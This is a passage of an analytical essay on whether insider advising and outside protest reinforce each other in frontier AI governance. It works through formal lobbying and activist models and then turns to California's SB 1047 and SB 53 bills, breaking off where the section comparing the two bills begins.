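# Whether inside and outside strategies reinforce each other in frontier AI governance

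## Inside and outside strategies, and what is different about frontier AI

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, company policies and voluntary agreements that shape how companies build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who use an inside strategy try to change these rules through access to decision-makers, advice, employment or negotiation. Those who use an outside strategy put public, legal, commercial or electoral pressure on decision-makers. For example, a safety researcher who persuades managers at an AI company to set aside more computing power for safety work is using an inside strategy. Michael Trazzi used an outside strategy when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices to protest against the development of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Both examples come from Transformer's article *Will AI safety become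 a mass movement?*

Political scientists make much the same distinction when they study lobbying. *Outside Lobbying* (Tresch, 2021) defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers, for example on advisory boards or through personal contacts, and outside lobbying as influencing them indirectly by mobilizing public opinion. Both definitions need to be somewhat broader for frontier AI, because the decision-makers may be company executives and the pressure may come from a lawsuit or a lost customer.

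The terms describe actions rather than the people who take them, so an insider can use an outside strategy, as when an employee signs an open letter, and an outsider can use an inside one, as when the head of a protest group meets a minister. Tresch reports that most interest groups add some outside tactics to a standard repertoire of inside ones.

People worried about AI safety have historically preferred inside strategies. Transformer credits them with a part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Some campaigners conclude that inside work needs a public movement behind it. Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI UK, takes as a model the British abolitionists, who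 combined a campaign aimed at lawmakers with growing popular support. But scholars have long worried, Tresch notes, that groups damage their inside lobbying when they use outside tactics at the same time.

### What complementarity means

When Tresch calls inside and outside lobbying complementary, she means that groups use both. Economists use the word for something stronger. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, define two activities as complements when doing more of one increases the return from doing more of the other. Write V(i, o) for the result of an amount i of inside work and an amount o of outside work. The two are complements if the mixed partial derivative ∂²V/∂i∂o is positive. If each strategy is simply present (1) or absent (0), the condition becomes:

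V(1,1) − V(1,0) > V(0,1) − V(0,0)

In words, outside work adds more when insiders are also at work than when they are not.

Suppose a legislature has a 10% chance of passing an AI safety bill if nobody pushes for it, a 20% chance with inside work alone, and a 15% chance with outside work alone. These numbers are invented. The table below gives four possible outcomes of using both strategies.

| Pattern | Neither | Inside only | Outside only | Both | Outside work adds, without inside work | Outside work adds, with inside work |
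|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 10% | 20% | 15% | 40% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Independent effects | 10% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Substitution | 10% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Substitution with damage | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 5 points | −8 points |

If the effects are independent, the 10-point gain from inside work and the 5-point gain from outside work add up. Substitution might occur because a legislator needed only one good reason to vote yes and insiders had already supplied it. Damage might occur because a campaign embarrassed the legislator, who then stopped taking the insiders' calls. If the strategies are complementary, each makes the other more effective. At 40%, inside work adds 25 points alongside outside work, compared with 10 points without it.

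Using both strategies gives the best odds in three of the four rows, including the row for ordinary substitution. So a campaign can do better with both strategies than with either alone and still provide no evidence that they reinforce each other.

The answer can also depend on what one measures. Suppose a bill is eight votes short, and inside work wins over five legislators while outside work wins over five others. The two efforts add votes independently, but they are complements if the measure is laws passed, because the bill passes only with both.

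There is little reason to assume in advance that inside and outside strategies reinforce each other. Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 empirical studies of complementarity in organizations, nearly all of them firms. The 44 studies that tested interactions between a few specific elements, such as two management practices, had mixed results. The 29 that compared whole systems of practices largely found that the systems performed better. Political campaigns differ from firms, but the review is still a reason not to expect any two useful things to strengthen each other. Formal models, such as the one in Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* (2021), can specify the conditions under which inside and outside lobbying interact.

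### The main actors

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safety staff test those models and study how to keep them under control. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models or check a company's claims about risk without being employed by it, though they often need the company's permission to access what they are testing. Policy advisers work in think tanks, ministries and legislators' offices, where they turn technical concerns into proposals governments could adopt.

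Governments have also set up institutes to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited technical staff from leading AI companies. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

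The best-known protest groups are PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law, and Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence. Legislators can pass laws that bind companies, and the industry tries to influence who gets elected. According to Transformer, a network of political committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

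### Four features that may break the analogy

Research on lobbying usually deals with an interest group, a public and a legislator. Frontier AI differs from those cases in who the insiders are, who understands the subject, how steadily the public pays attention and who makes the decision.

Many of the insiders draw a salary from the company they want to restrain. A lobbyist whose advice a minister ignores can go to the newspapers and keep the job, but an employee who goes public may lose both the job and the access that made the inside strategy possible. An employee may therefore have to choose between the two strategies, even if their warning would carry unusual weight with the public. Employees who stay quiet, however, may weaken outside pressure if their company points to its safety work for reassurance while it builds ever more powerful models, which critics call "safetywashing".

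Expertise is also scarce. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes technical skill and often unpublished information, and the companies hold much of both. This could make the strategies reinforce each other more than they do elsewhere, because campaigners need insiders to tell them what to ask for. It could also bring the strategies into conflict. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer quoted by Transformer, expects a mass movement to "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, thinks specialists underestimate how well the public can grasp complex topics. Much of this dispute depends on whether the people who apply pressure must also supply the policy. If legislators respond to public urgency but rely on experts for the text of the law, protesters can help an adviser with a precise proposal even when their own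 demand is crude.

Salience is how much attention the public gives an issue compared with other issues. It is easy to confuse with concern, which is high for AI. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

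Far fewer Americans consider AI a top priority. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% named it as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% nine months earlier, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. Over the same period, opposition to a data center in the respondent's own community rose from 32% to 58%. In the spring, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections. Shortly before the elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

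A legislator can safely ignore a worry that will not decide anyone's vote. When public attention does surge, it helps insiders only if they have a proposal ready and can get it to the right person before the public moves on. Polls so far show that attention to AI can rise quickly, but not yet that it falls as quickly.

Finally, companies often make the decision themselves. ABC News described the American industry as "largely entrusted to police itself." In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. An executive holds no public hearings and faces no voters, so outsiders have to work through customers, investors, job applicants, courts or the company's reputation. Tresch reports that groups in closed political systems value outside lobbying more than groups in open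 ones. A private company is more closed than most parliaments, so by the same logic outside pressure should matter a great deal to people without access. The company's own employees may be almost the only people who can use an inside strategy.

However, the government sometimes makes the decision instead of the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models after a dispute over the release of one of them, Fable 5, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). By July 1 the government was preparing to lift them, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). No legislature voted on either step. A campaign that has spent a year learning how to influence a company's leadership may find that an official in Washington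 makes the decision for a few weeks.

### What would show that one strategy helped the other

Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

- Who decided?
- What did insiders do?
- What did outsiders do?
- What changed?
- What evidence shows that one strategy raised the effect of the other?

Documents and news reports often show who decided, who did what and what changed. Evidence of complementarity is much harder to find, because only one of the four combinations in the table above occurs in any given case. If a company faced both safety staff and protesters, nobody observed what the staff would have achieved without the protesters.

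The order of events alone does not show whether outside pressure helped insiders. Suppose protesters gather outside a company's office in March, and in May the company agrees to something its safety staff have wanted for a year. The protest may have helped the staff persuade the company. But the staff may already have won the argument in February, or the protest might have been enough without them. An accident at a rival company could have alarmed everyone, or the protesters may have turned out because a change already looked likely.

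The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile, and Transformer describes how more moderate groups then gained influence and won policy changes. This sequence fits complementarity, but gas prices in Britain were also rising steeply at the time, which would have drawn attention to badly insulated homes even without the roadblocks.

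Scholars of social movements have struggled with this problem for decades. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb calls it causal complexity, meaning that parties, interest groups, the media and public opinion all influence the same policy as the movement. Della Porta and Zamponi (2023), in *Social Movements' and Civil Society's Outcomes and Recent Success Cases*, add that movements never act alone, so credit for a success is hard to assign.

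*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) offers limited statistical evidence by comparing American ecology, antinuclear and peace protests between 1975 and 1995 with later changes in policy. Giugni distinguished an indirect effect, in which protest first shifts public opinion or wins political allies and these then shift policy, from a joint effect, in which protest works only while allies or favorable opinion are also present. An indirect effect produces a clear sequence of events but involves no complementarity. Giugni found no direct or indirect effects on policy, but he did find some joint effects. For instance, federal environmental spending grew more after years in which ecology protests coincided with supportive statements from politicians.

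This looks like complementarity, but the test cannot establish it. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each analysis. His models included the product of protest and support but not each variable separately, so the product may be picking up the effect of only one of them. He acknowledges the problem and urges caution. He also tested lobbying, using campaign spending as a rough measure, but he replaced protest with it in the models rather than combining the two.

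For single cases, more persuasive evidence would be a request that executives refused before a public campaign and accepted in the same terms during it, with little else changed. Records from the time that give the decision-makers' reasons would be better still. A comparison of two similar companies, both with active safety staff and only one facing protests, would estimate what protest adds when insiders are present. Showing that the two strategies reinforce each other would also require the same comparison between companies without such staff, which may be hard to find among the leading developers. Testimony is somewhat weaker evidence, since campaigners like to claim credit and executives rarely want to look as if they gave in. It counts for more when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when an executive admits that a protest changed a decision.

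## Two formal models of how the strategies reinforce each other

Researchers can rarely tell from real cases what one strategy would have achieved without the other. In a formal model, they can remove a player, solve the game again and see how much the others achieve. The result depends on the model's assumptions, so it is useful for frontier AI only where those assumptions roughly fit. Wolton models a politician deciding what to put in a bill, and Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, model companies deciding how far to restrain themselves.

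### When a politician decides

The 2016 version of Wolton's model has three players: a politician who wants a reform, an interest group that wants the same reform, and an interest group that wants no change. The politician chooses the size of the bill, b, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full reform that she and her ally want). Each group is either strong or weak. A strong group can lobby more cheaply, perhaps because its members give readily, and only the group itself knows which type it is. The game runs as follows:

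1. Both groups lobby the politician privately. They tell her how strong they are and can spend money to make the message believable.
2. The politician chooses b.
3. The opposing group decides whether to campaign against the bill in public. If it stays quiet, the bill passes.
4. If it campaigns, the politician gives up, defends the bill alone or asks her ally for help.
5. If she asks, the ally decides whether to campaign for the bill. If it refuses, the bill fails.

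If the politician defends a bill that is attacked, it passes with probability p, whether or not her ally helps. Her payoff is the size of the change that becomes law, minus k if she defends the bill alone or k/2 if her ally campaigns too.

Inside lobbying can therefore change only the content of a bill, and outside lobbying only whether it passes. This is a simplification, but Wolton cites evidence that lobbyists and members of Congress see the division in much the same way. His examples of outside lobbying include the 1993 advertising against President Clinton's health care reform.

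Suppose p = 0.6 and k = 0.8, and opponents attack a full reform (b = 1). Defending it alone gives the politician 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 she gets from giving up, so she gives up. If her ally campaigns, defending it gives her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she defends it. The ally raises the bill's chances from zero to 60% by making her willing to defend it, but would not improve the odds of a bill she would have defended anyway.

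This example shows the mechanism at its simplest, but Wolton rules out a politician this weak by assuming that she would defend at least a moderate bill on her own, which requires k to be smaller than p. Suppose instead that p stays at 0.6, k falls to 0.2, and a campaign would cost the opponents 0.18. Attacking cuts the expected change from b to 0.6b, which is worth 0.4b to the opponents, so they attack only if b is above 0.45.

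The politician can therefore pass a compromise worth 0.45 without a fight. Fighting alone for the full reform would give her 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so she compromises. With a reliable ally, fighting would give her 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so she proposes the full reform. The prospect of outside support thus changes the content of the bill before anyone has campaigned, but it also creates a 40% risk that no reform passes.

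The ally may not be eager to help. Suppose it is strong and a campaign would cost it 0.3. If the politician knows this, the ally ends up with 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If it could pass for weak, it would get the compromise of 0.45 without campaigning. In Wolton's solution, a weak group spends money on inside lobbying to prove that it is weak. With these numbers, half a unit of inside lobbying is enough. A strong group could copy that for 0.15, but it would end up with 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3, no more than it gets by campaigning. Many campaign groups seem unlikely to spend money to prove they are weak. It is more realistic to worry that a group that could mobilize the public may prefer to let the politician bear the cost.

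The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which strong and weak allies behave alike. The politician then learns nothing about her ally's strength and settles for the compromise, so even a strong outside ally does not help the reform.

Opponents have an easier task. In the example, they cut the bill from 1 to 0.45 without spending anything, because the politician expected an attack. In a blog post about the research, Wolton (2016) explains that an opponent's threat works when it doesn't have to be carried out, unlike an ally's promise. Leading the Future, the "pro-AI" political network, could therefore weaken an AI bill without advertising against it. But a very strong opponent can provoke a fight. If a campaign cost the opponents only 0.14, they would accept nothing above 0.35, and the politician would do better to defend the full reform alone, with a payoff of 0.4.

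The two strategies can complement each other here because the expected change is the bill's size, b, times its chance of passing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adviser can raise b from 0.5 to 0.7 and a public campaign can raise the chance of passing from 40% to 60%. The campaign adds 0.10 to the expected change without the adviser and 0.14 with the adviser. But stronger bills attract stronger opposition. If the campaign could raise the stronger bill's chance of passing from 40% to only 50%, it would add just 0.07, and the two strategies would be substitutes.

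This kind of complementarity would be hard to find in spending records. When allies reveal their type in Wolton's model, a strong ally spends only on outside lobbying, and a weak ally spends either only on inside lobbying or nothing at all. A researcher who checked whether the same groups paid for both could easily conclude that the strategies were unrelated.

The version published in 2021 keeps the three players and the division between a bill's content and its fate, but focuses more on the reforms themselves, judging by its abstract. In 2016 Wolton mainly warned researchers that inside spending is a poor measure of influence. Of the 25 groups that members of Congress and their staff considered most powerful in 1999, only four were among the top 25 spenders on lobbying. In the 2021 abstract, inside spending is associated with compromises, which indicate that defenders of the status quo have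 influence, and outside lobbying with comprehensive reforms, which indicate that the side seeking change has power. In the 2016 version, at least, the politician chooses the ambitious bill because she already expects help in defending it, so the association doesn't show that a campaign group could turn a modest bill into a comprehensive one just by holding more rallies.

### When companies decide

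Private politics means trying to change a company's conduct directly, without a new law. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) distinguishes two types of group that do this. A cooperative activist works with a company and offers it expertise, endorsement or protection, as the Environmental Defense Fund did when it opened an office in Bentonville, Arkansas, to work with Walmart. A confrontational activist threatens a company with a harmful campaign. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, staged protests at Staples office supply stores.

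A company that works with a cooperative activist may gain protection from a confrontational campaign. The stronger the threat of such a campaign, the more that protection is worth and the more the cooperative activist can ask for. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, which is a change, for better or worse, that a radical group causes in moderates' support or bargaining power.

Baron and colleagues built on the earlier model with a game about internet privacy. Two companies, Adcom and Tracker, can identify people's computers and use the information to sell advertising. Tracker cares only about profit. Adcom is self-regulating, meaning it has already adopted some of the restraint activists want, in this case a basic privacy policy. The cooperative activist, PrivacyPlus, can work with only one company, and the confrontational activist, Stryker, campaigns against the other.

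1. Stryker's budget, which may include a contribution from PrivacyPlus, determines the harm h that its campaign would do.
2. Each company offers PrivacyPlus a stronger privacy policy. The size of the offer, x, is the profit the company would lose by adopting it.
3. PrivacyPlus picks a company. That company adopts the policy it offered and gains a reward r, the extra revenue from PrivacyPlus's endorsement.
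4. Stryker campaigns against the other company, which gives in and adopts a policy that costs it h.

The company that wins the partnership gains r and gives up x, so its profit changes by r − x. The loser's profit changes by −h. Winning is better as long as r − x > −h, or x < r + h. If one company offers less than this limit, the other can gain by offering slightly more, so competition pushes both offers up to

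x = r + h

If the reward is $20 and the threatened harm is $30, each company offers $50. Once Stryker has made its threat, the winner and the loser both end up $30 worse off.

The table below compares the privacy protection gained under all four combinations of the strategies in the game, measured in dollars of lost profit. It assumes that if Stryker acts alone, it campaigns against one company and the other concedes nothing.

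| Active groups | PrivacyPlus's partner | Stryker's target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | $0 |
| PrivacyPlus only | $20 | – | $20 |
| Stryker only | – | $30 | $30 |
| Both | $50 | $30 | $80 |

Stryker adds $30 without PrivacyPlus and $60 with it, so the strategies are complementary. When PrivacyPlus is present, a single campaign puts pressure on two companies because each has to bid for the one available shield. If Stryker could campaign against both companies at once, it would add $60 on its own, and the two effects would be additive. Complementarity in this game therefore depends on confrontational activists having too few resources to campaign against every company.

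### Unequal threats and favoritism

Stryker may threaten one company more than the other, and PrivacyPlus may prefer one as a partner. Baron and colleagues represent this preference as a bonus that PrivacyPlus adds to Adcom's offer when it compares the two. The companies do not know the size of the bonus, only the range it comes from. Call the top of that range B and its average m. If Adcom faces harm hₐ and Tracker faces harm hₜ, their best offers are

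xₐ = r + ⅔hₐ + ⅓hₜ − B + ⅔m

xₜ = r + ⅔hₜ + ⅓hₐ − B + 4⁄3 m

Each company's offer depends mostly on the threat to itself, but also on the threat to its rival, because a more threatened rival bids more. Uncertainty about the bonus lowers both offers, since a slightly higher bid no longer guarantees the partnership. If PrivacyPlus is known to have no preference and the threats are equal, both formulas reduce to r + h.

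Suppose the bonus lies between −$2 and $8, so that B is 8 and m is 3. With r = $20 and a threat of $30 to each company, Adcom offers $44 and Tracker offers $46, and Adcom still wins the partnership 60% of the time. If Stryker raises its threat against Tracker to $45, Adcom offers $49 and Tracker offers $56, and Tracker wins 90% of the time. Both companies offer more under the harsher threat, but the partnership usually goes to Tracker, the less careful company, leaving Adcom to face a campaign.

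### What an online game can show

Baron and colleagues then ran the game with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read a briefing, played one role for 6 to 12 minutes and earned between $1.00 and $1.50. The researchers dropped people who misunderstood the setting, which left 837 responses. The reward was $20. The threatened harm was $30 if PrivacyPlus gave nothing to Stryker's campaign, $45 if it gave $10, and $52 if it gave $20.

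The formula r + h predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72. The mean offers were $8 to $14 lower, but they rose with the threat. The researchers also dropped anyone who lowered an offer when the harm went up, which makes this increase weaker evidence. Uncertainty about favoritism or caution about overbidding could explain why the offers fell short, but caution would not explain why Adcom players offered less than Tracker players.

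Few participants made full use of the link between the two activists. A PrivacyPlus player who cared only about the partner's concession should have given Stryker $10, which raised the harm by $15. A player who also valued Stryker's results should have given $20. But 32% gave nothing, about half gave $10 and 17% gave $20. Baron and colleagues infer that those who gave nothing did not see how the campaign helped them. Some may also have disliked paying for a campaign meant to cause harm. Either way, real advisers may also fail to support campaigners who strengthen their position.

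The clearest result is that players favored Adcom, the self-regulating company. About 69% of PrivacyPlus players chose it, even though a computer had drawn both companies' offers from the same range. In a separate group, where Stryker players could set a different budget for each company, they spent about $12 against Adcom and $20 or more against Tracker.

The researchers then simulated each version of the game 120,000 times by combining randomly drawn players. Adcom won the partnership in 67% to 70% of games when the threats were equal, but in only 51% to 63% when Stryker could treat the companies differently. As in the formulas, Stryker's leniency toward Adcom made Tracker bid relatively harder for the shield.

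The experiment cannot show that executives fear activists or give in to them, because play lasted only a few minutes, the players did not interact, and PrivacyPlus's briefing stated that a company's best response to a campaign was to concede. Baron and colleagues say the experiment is meant to measure favoritism, awareness and objectives, not to test the theory. It does show that a company can win favor with very little, since Adcom had only a mission statement that mentioned privacy and a policy that cost it $10. If real activists behave similarly, an AI company with a visible safety program may face milder campaigns and also get away with conceding less.

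Research on real companies gives better evidence that shields exist. In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) studied 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies, and tried to account for companies and groups choosing whom to work with. Companies faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits when they worked with a group that was well connected in the movement or known for mobilizing its grassroots. Criticism from others, such as the media, also declined.

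### Conditions for complementarity

In the political model, outside support strengthens a reform under these conditions:

- The politician already wants the reform.
- An ally's campaign makes the bill cheaper to defend.
- The politician knows that the ally can campaign, and the ally does so when she needs it.
- A more ambitious bill does not provoke so much opposition that it cancels the benefit.

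In the company model, the conditions are:

- The adviser is free to choose partners, and companies compete for the adviser.
- Outsiders honor the shield.
- The threat of a campaign is credible, but campaigners cannot target every company at once.
- The company carries out what it offers.
- The cooperative and confrontational activists want compatible things.
- The concession costs the company no more than r + h.

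### How well frontier AI fits

Employment weakens the bidding because a safety researcher on one company's payroll cannot offer to endorse its rival, whereas PrivacyPlus can go to either company. If only one company can make a deal, competition no longer forces its offer up. The deal is still worth r + h to the company, so if the two sides split that value evenly, the company concedes $25 instead of $50. An extra dollar of threatened harm then adds 50 cents to the concession, so the strategies still reinforce each other, but half as much. An employee who cannot afford to quit will probably get less than half of the deal's value.

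Employees with scarce expertise have more power. A researcher whom several companies want to hire can choose among them, much as PrivacyPlus does, and can threaten to leave. But if that researcher leaves a careless company for a careful one, the careless company may lose its best internal critic.

Independent advisers also face some constraints. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe?* describes a study by Odziemkowska of 500 large American companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. The study found more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships. Companies often looked for a partner only after activists had targeted them, when willing partners were harder to find. The risk of a backlash from other groups was among the main obstacles.

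A company's scandal can also hurt the groups that advise it. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) studied this danger after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Donations to groups that had worked with BP or any other oil and gas company fell by more than half, according to Rotman Insights Hub. An AI safety organization that endorsed a company would risk a similar loss if one of the company's models caused a disaster.

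The shield may be harder to provide in AI than in environmental politics. Let s be the probability that campaigners leave a company alone once it has a cooperative partner. The most the company will offer then falls from r + h to r + sh. With r = $20 and h = $30, it will pay up to $50 for a partner whose shield always works and up to $35 for one whose shield works half the time. If the shield never works, the company will pay up to $20, the same as if there were no campaigners.

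PauseAI and Stop AI object to developing the most powerful systems, so they have little reason to spare a company that has only accepted advice on how to test those systems. Shields also tend to cover only one issue. Baron and colleagues note that unions kept campaigning against Walmart while it worked with environmentalists. Likewise, an adviser on model safety cannot stop neighbors from opposing a data center.

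In the evidence from *Ripple effects*, the groups that reduced hostility had standing in the wider movement. An employee who seeks change from within a company may find it hard to build that standing without worrying the employer, so a well-connected nonprofit seems more likely to provide protection than a company's own safety team.

Rapid swings in salience make threats and promises less credible. Suppose a campaign would cost a company $30 if the public were paying attention and nothing otherwise. If the company puts the chance of attention at one in three, the expected harm is $10, and it will offer at most $30 for a shield. It may do better to wait a few months. A politician faces a similar risk because she has to choose the content of her bill before opponents attack it, and an ally who could draw a large crowd in spring may draw few people by autumn. In Wolton's model, an ally that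 is strong at the start stays strong.

Checking whether a company has kept its word also takes expertise. In the privacy game, an offer automatically becomes policy, but an AI company can promise careful testing and deliver something weaker, and few outsiders could detect the difference. In Academy of Management's *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, Odziemkowska argues that outside targeting leads to collaboration only when the wider movement accepts such partnerships and the company's reputation suggests that it will follow through. Outside evaluators could help verify a company's promises if it gives them enough access.

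*Lobbying global venues* (2024), a study of lobbying over global internet privacy rules, argues that groups invest in both inside and outside lobbying when the policy is complex and they have more resources. Both conditions could apply to some AI safety groups.

Which model applies depends on who is making the decision, and sometimes neither does. In Wolton's model, the politician already agrees with the reformers and needs help against their opponents, so it is a poor guide to a legislator who has yet to be convinced, or to an official who can impose export controls without a vote. The privacy game fits companies better, but only while they can decide for themselves. If a company expects the government to overrule it, protection from activists is less useful to it.

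### When rivals make a concession too expensive

In the privacy game, a company can offer exactly as much protection as it is willing to pay for. Some demands on AI companies are harder to meet in part. A company may lose little by publishing more of its test results, but if it delays a new model and its rivals keep going, it could lose customers, investors and staff.

This illustration uses the experiment's values of r = $20 and h = $30, changed to millions of dollars. The other numbers are hypothetical. An adviser asks a company to delay a model by three months. The delay would cost $35 million if rivals also waited and $75 million if they did not. If the company refuses, it loses the partnership and suffers the full harm of the campaign.

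| Situation | Cost of delay | Result if it accepts | Result if it refuses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals wait, h = 30 | 35 | 20 − 35 = −15 | −30 | Accept |
| Rivals continue, h = 30 | 75 | 20 − 75 = −55 | −30 | Refuse |
| Rivals continue, h = 45 | 75 | 20 − 75 = −55 | −45 | Refuse |
| Rivals continue, h = 60 | 75 | 20 − 75 = −55 | −60 | Accept |

When rivals continue, the company still prefers to endure the campaign if the threat rises from $30 million to $45 million. At $60 million it gives in, but only because the adviser also offers a $20 million reward. Neither the threat nor the reward alone would match the $75 million cost. The two strategies are strongly complementary near this threshold and have no effect on the decision well below it.

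Campaigners could try to double the threat, though a small protest group may not be able to. They could also try to lower the cost of the concession. If a law or agreement made the rivals wait too, the cost would fall to $35 million, and the original $30 million threat plus the adviser's reward would be enough.

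## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required frontier AI companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, and many of the same groups fought over them. These two fights are about as close as frontier AI policy has come to what political scientists usually study, which is interest groups competing to influence elected officials. The comparison is imperfect because the bill's content, at least one company's position and federal policy all changed between the two decisions.

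### SB 1047 in the legislature

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 by June 2024.

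Legislative staff used public warnings as well as private advice. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took up the bill that month, the staff analysis opened with a long quotation from a public letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks as grave as human extinction. This is one of the few places in the case where an outside tactic visibly contributed to inside work, although it is hard to say that it changed any votes.

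The companies also used both inside and outside strategies. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers, and the startup incubator Y Combinator joined more than 130 founders in a letter warning that the bill could "kill California tech," as The Markup (2024) reported. Bengio and Hinton (2024), two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a letter supporting the bill as an important and reasonable first step.

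On August 15 the bill cleared another committee with amendments that Anthropic and others had proposed, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the sponsors, describes the changes. The state could now seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Companies no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments also removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence law. A few amendments made the bill stricter. For example, companies would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead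 of sending them only to the regulator.

These concessions partly won over one company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Most opponents did not change their position. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), opponents accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them, an objection that softer penalties did not address.

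### The letter from AI company employees

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. In an open letter, more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, urged Governor Newsom to sign it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the service workers' union SEIU also backed the bill. Supporters cited a poll in which 77% of Californians favored making companies test AI models for safety risks. The poll is weak evidence of support for SB 1047 because one of the bill's sponsors ran it and, as the encyclopedia article describes it, the question was only about testing.

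On September 9, 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and could adopt reasonable safeguards. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI.

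Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers on the day of publication. Of these, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The total still working in the industry was higher because it also included people such as Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which by then did not oppose the bill.

While their employers were telling the governor that the bill would do damage, the 37 contradicted them under their own names, at some risk to their careers. Unlike a union or a film star, they also had the expertise to judge whether the required tests were practical. This made the letter more likely than most outside tactics to strengthen the sponsors' case with the governor. But Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days later, and he did not mention the letter when he explained why.

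### The veto and the working group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security." It applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

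The first two reasons are in tension, since one suggests that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much. Senator Scott Wiener made a similar complaint in a statement from his office. However, Newsom accepted the bill's premise. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, and that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the threats.

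Newsom also announced the same day that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop its approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the resulting working group. Its June 2025 report favored transparency about risks, a system for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation of companies' safety measures. Wiener then built SB 53 around parts of the report.

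### What changed between the two bills

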